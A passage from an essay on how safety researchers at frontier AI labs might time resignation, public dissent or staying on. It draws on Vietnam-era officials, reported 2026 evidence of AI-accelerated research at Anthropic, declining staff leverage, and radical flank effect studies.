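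This is one participant's account, and Thomson didn't compare the silent officials with a group who had spoken out. The officials' fear was realistic, since Weisband and Franck found that Americans who resigned in protest seldom returned to government. But the officials seem to have overestimated how much good their effectiveness would do later.

### Writing red lines in advance

One defence is a personal red line, a condition under which a staff member has already decided to act. She writes it while she has time to think calmly, because in the week of a launch her friends at work will be exhausted and want her to agree. "If the lab becomes reckless" is too vague. She needs to specify an event she can observe, the action she will take and a deadline. For example, she might write that if the lab launches a model whose safeguards she can defeat within a day, and the board rejects her written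 objection, she will resign publicly within 30 days.

She can add a milder line that commits her only to reviewing her position with two friends outside the lab. If she keeps confidential details out of both lines, she can give these friends a copy and ask them to check on her every few months. She will also find it easier to keep her word if she has lived well below her salary and has some friends who don't work at the lab. If all this raised u from 0.6 to 0.9, the pessimistic threshold would fall from 6.8 to about 4.5.

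A private promise might not raise u much. Anthropic rewrote its public pledge to pause, and a private promise is easier to rewrite. Publishing her red lines would make it more embarrassing to move them, but managers might read them as a threat and keep her away from the tests she needs to see. She will also fail to foresee some dangers, and some of her lines may turn out to be foolish. A reasonable compromise is for her to break the rule only after explaining to the same friends, in writing, why she isn't acting.

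### Recognising the moment

Thomson thought the last and best chance to get out of Vietnam came in the summer of 1964, when Johnson asked his advisers for a wide range of options to consider after the election. They gave him one serious option, bombing the North, and two that no president could have chosen. Preparing the options may have looked like routine paperwork at the time. Thomson was writing nearly four years later, when the stakes were much easier to see.

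The people best able to see it were often absent. As an issue became more sensitive, senior generalists took over from the specialists, and in a crisis they considered some papers too secret for the specialists to review. Doubters who were still involved kept reassuring themselves that peace talks would come within six months, because the war "simply can't go on".

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a numerical threshold may not make the decisive moment much easier to spot. The company had set a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up its research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then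 the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026). The threshold is two times, near the middle of that range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment,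 concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can't check who is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR saw the redacted evidence, but wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure what to make of it.

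A researcher who can see unreleased models can judge much better than one who can't whether AI research is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Even METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that progress in 2026 would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors at a runaway pace, may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Access to unreleased models is therefore a reason for a researcher to stay, and the lack of it is a reason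 for her colleague on an unrelated product to stop waiting.

If she waits for proof, she will probably be too late. She could instead decide to act on the first credible sign that the lab has crossed a threshold. That would raise r, but some signs would be false alarms, so acting would achieve less on average.

### What short timelines change

The decisive moment may be close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. METR's index could also exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy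 to check.

The table shows how large g has to be for different waiting times, leaving out ordinary work.

| | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (d = 0.3, r = 0.5, u = 0.6) | 4.0 | 6.8 | 19.8 |
| Optimistic (d = 0.1, r = 0.8, u = 0.9) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

All else equal, short timelines favour waiting, because there is less time in which a safety staff member could lose her position. If she is pessimistic about keeping it and expects to wait five years, a later moment would have to be about 20 times as valuable as this one to justify waiting, which is hard to believe.

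But everything else probably isn't equal. Labs may become more suspicious as the stakes rise, and the October firings at OpenAI suggest that a tense few weeks can be much riskier than an ordinary year. If d doubles to 0.6, the pessimistic six-month figure goes from 4.0 to 5.3. What she does now also matters more if the decisive moment is near. New laws and testing routines take months to set up, so if she wants them in place by next summer, she has to push for them now. For that kind of work, g could be below 1.

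She can estimate g by multiplying the later decision's stakes by her chance of winning it, both relative to the current decision. Thomson thought executives become harder to persuade over time, because each decision gives them a bigger stake in having been right and one more decision to repudiate if they change their minds. If ten times as much depends on the later decision but she is only a third as likely to win, g is about 3.3, which is enough for the optimist in every column but never enough for the pessimist. Her chances could also improve. OpenAI's executives shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer of embarrassing incidents, so an employee who waits for the next scandal may find them unusually receptive, though she can't know when it will come.

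A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less, would increase g and leave her very little time to act. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei himself wants a law with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI").

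Suppose a safety employee has been saving her influence for the decision on whether to let a new model help build its successor. Under Anthropic's rule, she would have two weeks to test the model, argue with her managers, go to the board and, if that failed, speak publicly. She might manage this if she had her allies, lawyer and draft statement ready beforehand. If she had spent two years avoiding the subject, she would first have to explain to everyone why she had changed her mind.

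### Whether staff become easier to replace

A researcher who keeps her job for two years could still lose her leverage if the lab comes to need her less. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Garrison Lovely argues that AI researchers are working to make themselves obsolete and that, if they succeed, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does. A company that can fully automate AI research could replace its most expensive workers with chips. Lovely advises researchers to think carefully about how to use their power while they have it.

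Labs' own figures suggest that this has begun. Anthropic says that Claude writes at least 80% of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It had put the share at under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. AI may replace human judgement too. In Anthropic's comparison of research sessions, its best model picked a better next step than the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news.

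These figures are all self-reported, and the most dramatic one is probably the least reliable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. If everyone did 12 times as much, it would be odd for the company's progress only to double, unless something else was holding it back. METR also found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

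*AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to safety staff. A threat to leave works only if leaving creates a problem that the lab can't solve another way, and the post guesses that safety talent will stay scarce for another 12 to 18 months. Some commenters thought this was too optimistic. One suggested that labs may fund safety research mainly to keep their star capabilities researchers happy, in which case automating safety research changes nothing until AI can replace those researchers too. Another said it was "really, really false" that safety staff have no leverage.

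The model has to account for fading leverage as well as the chance of losing the job. If a staff member's leverage halves every year, she has a quarter of it left after two years, so g must be four times as large. This raises the pessimistic threshold to about 27 and the optimistic one to about 6.9. Someone who expects her leverage to fade this fast should act early even if she trusts her own courage.

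Staff at Google DeepMind in the UK may have reasoned this way when they voted to unionise in spring 2026, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. They wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. If Google rejects these demands, they are considering "research strikes", in which they would keep making minor updates but avoid any work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. Such a strike would put much less pressure on Google once AI could do the strikers' work.

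### Fewer people with more power

Automation could also make the remaining staff more powerful. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would be responsible for far more of what the lab does. Ten worried employees would make up 10% of a company of 100, compared with 1% of a company of 1,000.

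The remaining people may also do the jobs that limit how fast everything else can go. Anthropic says that as Claude writes more code, human review of that code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it becomes faster. Suppose review takes 10% of the time needed to build a model, and AI reduces the other 90% to nothing. The whole process becomes only ten times as fast, and all the remaining time is spent on review. A reviewer who takes an extra week now delays all of the work instead of just one part of it.

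Labs won't necessarily have fewer staff, at least at first. In the economist Johan Fourie's model in *AI and the Research Team*, AI makes research cheaper, which lets a laboratory grow, but it also automates team members' tasks, which shrinks the team. Team size therefore has at most one peak as AI improves. If labs follow this pattern and haven't reached the peak, an individual researcher may have more colleagues and less power before the reverse happens.

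However, a lab can choose which 100 people to keep. As Vietnam became a more critical issue, the government replaced its pessimistic experts with loyal fixers whom Thomson called "can-do guys". An executive picking a small team to supervise a powerful model may prefer people who have never delayed a launch. Because review slows everything down, the lab also has a strong reason to automate it next.

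At least one lab currently seems to want more people working on safety. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Amodei says more than 100 will follow, including leaders of capabilities work. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that when recruits tell competitors they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, the competitors almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, safety-minded researchers still have some power because labs want to hire them. But an individual safety researcher at Anthropic will soon have many more colleagues who could take over her work if she resigned.

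Her timing should therefore depend on where her leverage comes from. If the lab listens because it would struggle to replace her, she has good reason to use that leverage soon, preferably together with others. If a launch can't go ahead without her signature, she may have more power in two years than now, so waiting makes more sense. She should still occasionally refuse to sign before then, so that she and her managers know she can.

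## How those who leave and those who stay affect each other

When a researcher resigns, speaks out or keeps quiet, she changes what her colleagues can achieve. If she leaves, they lose an ally in meetings, though executives may worry that others will follow her. If she stays and says nothing, a colleague who has criticised the lab publicly looks more isolated.

### When the most outspoken leave first

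Hirschman wrote that voice could be "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members left, as the Nigerian railway's most vocal customers did when they switched to lorries. The government owned and subsidised the railway, so its managers didn't much mind the lost revenue, according to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*.

Labs have no such subsidy, but they don't lose customers when a safety researcher resigns, and the next launch may go more smoothly. Levine similarly points out in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that when families leave city schools, the officials who run them have less work and fewer troublesome people to deal with. He adds that the officials can tell how many families left but not why. A researcher can explain why she resigned, but her managers may still be glad to see her go.

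As a made-up example, suppose a safety team has twenty members, and executives reconsider a launch only if at least three members object. Five outspoken members each have a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous launch, the other fifteen each have a 10% chance, and each person decides independently.

| Team | Average number of objections | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 4.5 | 90% |
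| The fifteen who remain after the outspoken five leave | 1.5 | 18% |
| The fifteen plus five equally cautious recruits | 2.0 | 32% |

The team loses a quarter of its members but two-thirds of its objections. To get back to 90% without new recruits, each of the remaining fifteen would have to become about three times as likely to object. Some might speak up more if they had been leaving the arguments to their bolder colleagues. But others may have spoken only after someone else did, and they would now be quieter.

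### When the threat of leaving helps

Hirschman didn't treat exit and voice as mutually exclusive. He thought managers would listen more closely to an important member who could leave. In the example, if the five resignations frightened executives into reconsidering a launch after a single objection, the remaining fifteen would have a 79% chance of getting a hearing, not far below the original 90%.

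The five might do better by threatening to leave. Suppose a two-month delay would cost the lab $20 million, and losing all five would cost it $30 million because later launches would have to wait for new testers. Executives who cared only about money should agree to the delay if they thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that the five meant it. The threat is useless if the executives would be happy to lose them.

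Once the five have gone, the lab has already absorbed the loss, and any new threat to resign must come from people who have just chosen to stay. A departure can still make their threat more believable by showing that safety staff do resign. One or two resignations may therefore strengthen a team that still has several members willing to follow, but if everyone willing to leave does so, nobody remains who can credibly threaten to. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back by threatening to quit, without having to leave. After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, the company disbanded their team.

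### The radical flank effect

People who leave publicly can still influence the lab from outside. Hirschman thought that the hippies, who dropped out of American society conspicuously, were closer to using voice than the pioneers, who had simply moved on. A former employee who demands a ban on superintelligence might make a two-month delay requested by someone still at the lab look modest. The former employee might also convince executives that everyone who worries about safety wants to shut the company down.

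Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. It is positive if the moderates gain support or concessions, and negative if the radicals discredit them. Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights groups. According to Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, he found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as more radical ones emerged.

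Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The description of one group varied between participants. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals, and it used either peaceful marches and teach-ins or harsher tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. The other group held peaceful demonstrations and was described the same way to everyone.

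Average support for the peaceful second group was 5.25 out of 7 among people who had just read about the harsh tactics, and 5.01 among the others. The second experiment, which was preregistered, had 1,656 participants and looked at climate groups. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the other group had damaged property and thrown stones at cars, and 69.3 when that other group had marched peacefully. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants seem to have seen the moderate group as less radical by contrast and identified with it more.

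In the animal rights experiment, harsh tactics lowered support for the radical group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. The first group's goals made no clear difference to support for the second group in either experiment. Critics of the labs mostly make drastic demands by polite means such as essays, interviews and testimony. These results suggest that their calls for a ban may do little to make a two-month delay look reasonable.

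Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design also favoured a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Later experiments in *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fake newspaper articles about protests and had less consistent results. In the first study, radicals increased support for the moderates, but in the second they only reduced support for themselves. Extreme protests can also hurt the cause as a whole. In six earlier experiments by Willer and two co-authors, such protests made people identify less with movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Simpson and colleagues found no such damage to support for animal rights or climate policy in general.

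### Protests against American dams

Executives are more like officials deciding on a permit than members of the public answering a survey. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt (2023) studied such officials through applications to license hydroelectric plants in the United States from 1987 to 2019. Some opponents filed formal objections, which the researchers classed as moderate, and some held protests, which they classed as radical. Because 94% of the applications eventually succeeded, the researchers measured how long each one took.

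Across all states, combining protests with formal objections had no clear effect. But in states where regulators had a lot of discretion, the combination came with a 90% longer wait for licences, or more than four extra years on average. Neither tactic alone had a clear effect there. Where regulators had little discretion, formal objections alone slowed licences, and the combination came with a 33% shorter wait. Grandy and Hiatt argue that regulators with discretion must answer to the public for their choices, so they make concessions to moderates to avoid more protests. Regulators with little discretion can blame the legislators who wrote the rules.

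The two tactics coincided in only about 2% of the observations, and protesters may have chosen projects that were unusual in other ways. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that radicals always help moderates or always hurt them.

A British study further supports the positive effect to some extent. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A UN climate summit at the same time may explain part of the overall rise.

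### What would have to be true at a lab

Safety staff would benefit in the same way only if executives distinguished them from the critics outside. Social Change Lab suspects that the effect works best in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. AI safety is a small field, where a public critic may recently have shared an office with someone who now tests models. Serving Anthropic staff made Jacob Coxon's account harder to dismiss by backing him, but this also made it harder to present them as the moderate alternative to him.

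The critics would also have to seem radical to the people making the decision. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicals by how far outside audiences accept their aims, language and tactics as legitimate. A resignation essay looks mild compared with blocking a motorway, but an executive might consider it a serious breach of loyalty. If so, the critics could have a radical flank effect on the lab's management even if they had none on the public.

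Finally, executives would need a moderate request they could grant and some reason to fear the consequences of refusing it. In principle, they resemble the regulators with a lot of discretion, since nobody forces them to launch. But they often say competition leaves them no choice, which lets them shift the blame much as some regulators did by pointing to the legislature. Safety staff may therefore gain most from outside critics on decisions that competition plainly doesn't dictate, such as whether to publish a test result.

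### How dissent can make it harder to stay

A lab that fears more public criticism could let its staff see less, which would leave safety researchers unable to warn anyone about the work hidden from them. OpenAI has restricted access through "tenting", under which employees can work only on projects for which they have clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff who knew about the project could discuss it only with others who had clearance.

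It is much less clear that dissent caused OpenAI's tighter security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the company began tightening security in 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE notes that this account comes from unnamed people close to OpenAI who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The first restrictions date from the year of the safety departures, but Leopold Aschenbrenner had himself asked for better protection against spies. The leak investigation of September 2026, in which OpenAI asked safety researchers to unlock their phones, is better evidence that a disclosure can make life harder for people who stay, though nobody has shown publicly who the source was or whether they meant to protest.

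Managers may also come to distrust safety teams in general. The evidence for this is mostly testimony from one side. For example, the researchers OpenAI fired in October claimed that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues into silence. OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Neel, who knew one lab well, predicted that public criticism would give safety staff a reputation as troublemakers.

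The idea that labs will stop hiring likely critics is more speculative. One of Buck Shlegeris's commenters raised it as a possibility, without claiming that any lab had done it. OpenAI has tightened its vetting of staff, reportedly to guard against spying. Such vetting could still put safety researchers at a disadvantage if it treats friends at outside organisations as a risk, since many of them have such friends. A lab could also end up with fewer critics if people who agree with those who left stop applying. Anthropic's recent expansion of its safety work is some evidence against such a decline.

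These risks give someone who leaves a reason to protect her former colleagues, for example by not repeating what they told her in private. They are a weaker reason for everyone to keep quiet, because staying silent won't preserve staff members' access if the lab is restricting it because of spies and competitors.

### Dividing the work

Activists with different tactics can complement each other, as some did in campaigning against deforestation. Grandy and Hiatt describe how the Rainforest Action Network organised protests and a boycott against Staples, the office supplies company, over paper linked to deforestation in Indonesia. This gave Staples a reason to act, and it then chose to work with the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group that it found acceptable to negotiate with.

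Safety staff could divide the work similarly. Some would stay to run the tests and keep a realistic proposal ready. Others would leave and say publicly what their former colleagues can't, and someone with evidence of a breach would take it to a regulator. On this view, Leike and the colleagues he asked to stay could make each other more effective. Staff might not need to plan this, since Grandy and Hiatt looked for signs of coordination between the protesters and the formal objectors and found none.

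But if nobody assigns the roles, people will tend to pick the one that suits them. All twenty members of a safety team could agree that a few of them should resign publicly, and each could sincerely conclude that she is more useful inside, where she also keeps her salary, her unvested equity and her friends. All twenty would then stay and keep quiet, and none would put pressure on the lab from outside. Speaking out can be the comfortable choice too. Hirschman had treated voice mainly as a burden until the protests over the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that it could be deeply fulfilling. A researcher who is exhausted by meetings may find it a relief to denounce the lab, even if nobody else can run its most important test.

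The team could reduce this problem by discussing the roles openly before a crisis. Someone with vested shares, savings and a public reputation can leave more easily than a new recruit, while the person whose tests nobody else can run has the best reason to stay. But managers who learned of such a discussion might treat it as a plot, and the member best suited to speaking publicly may also be the one whose departure would hurt the team most. A researcher who can't talk to her team could describe her position to friends outside the lab and ask which role they would give a stranger with her skills and savings. She should include at least one friend who left a lab and one who stayed, because people tend to recommend the choice they made.
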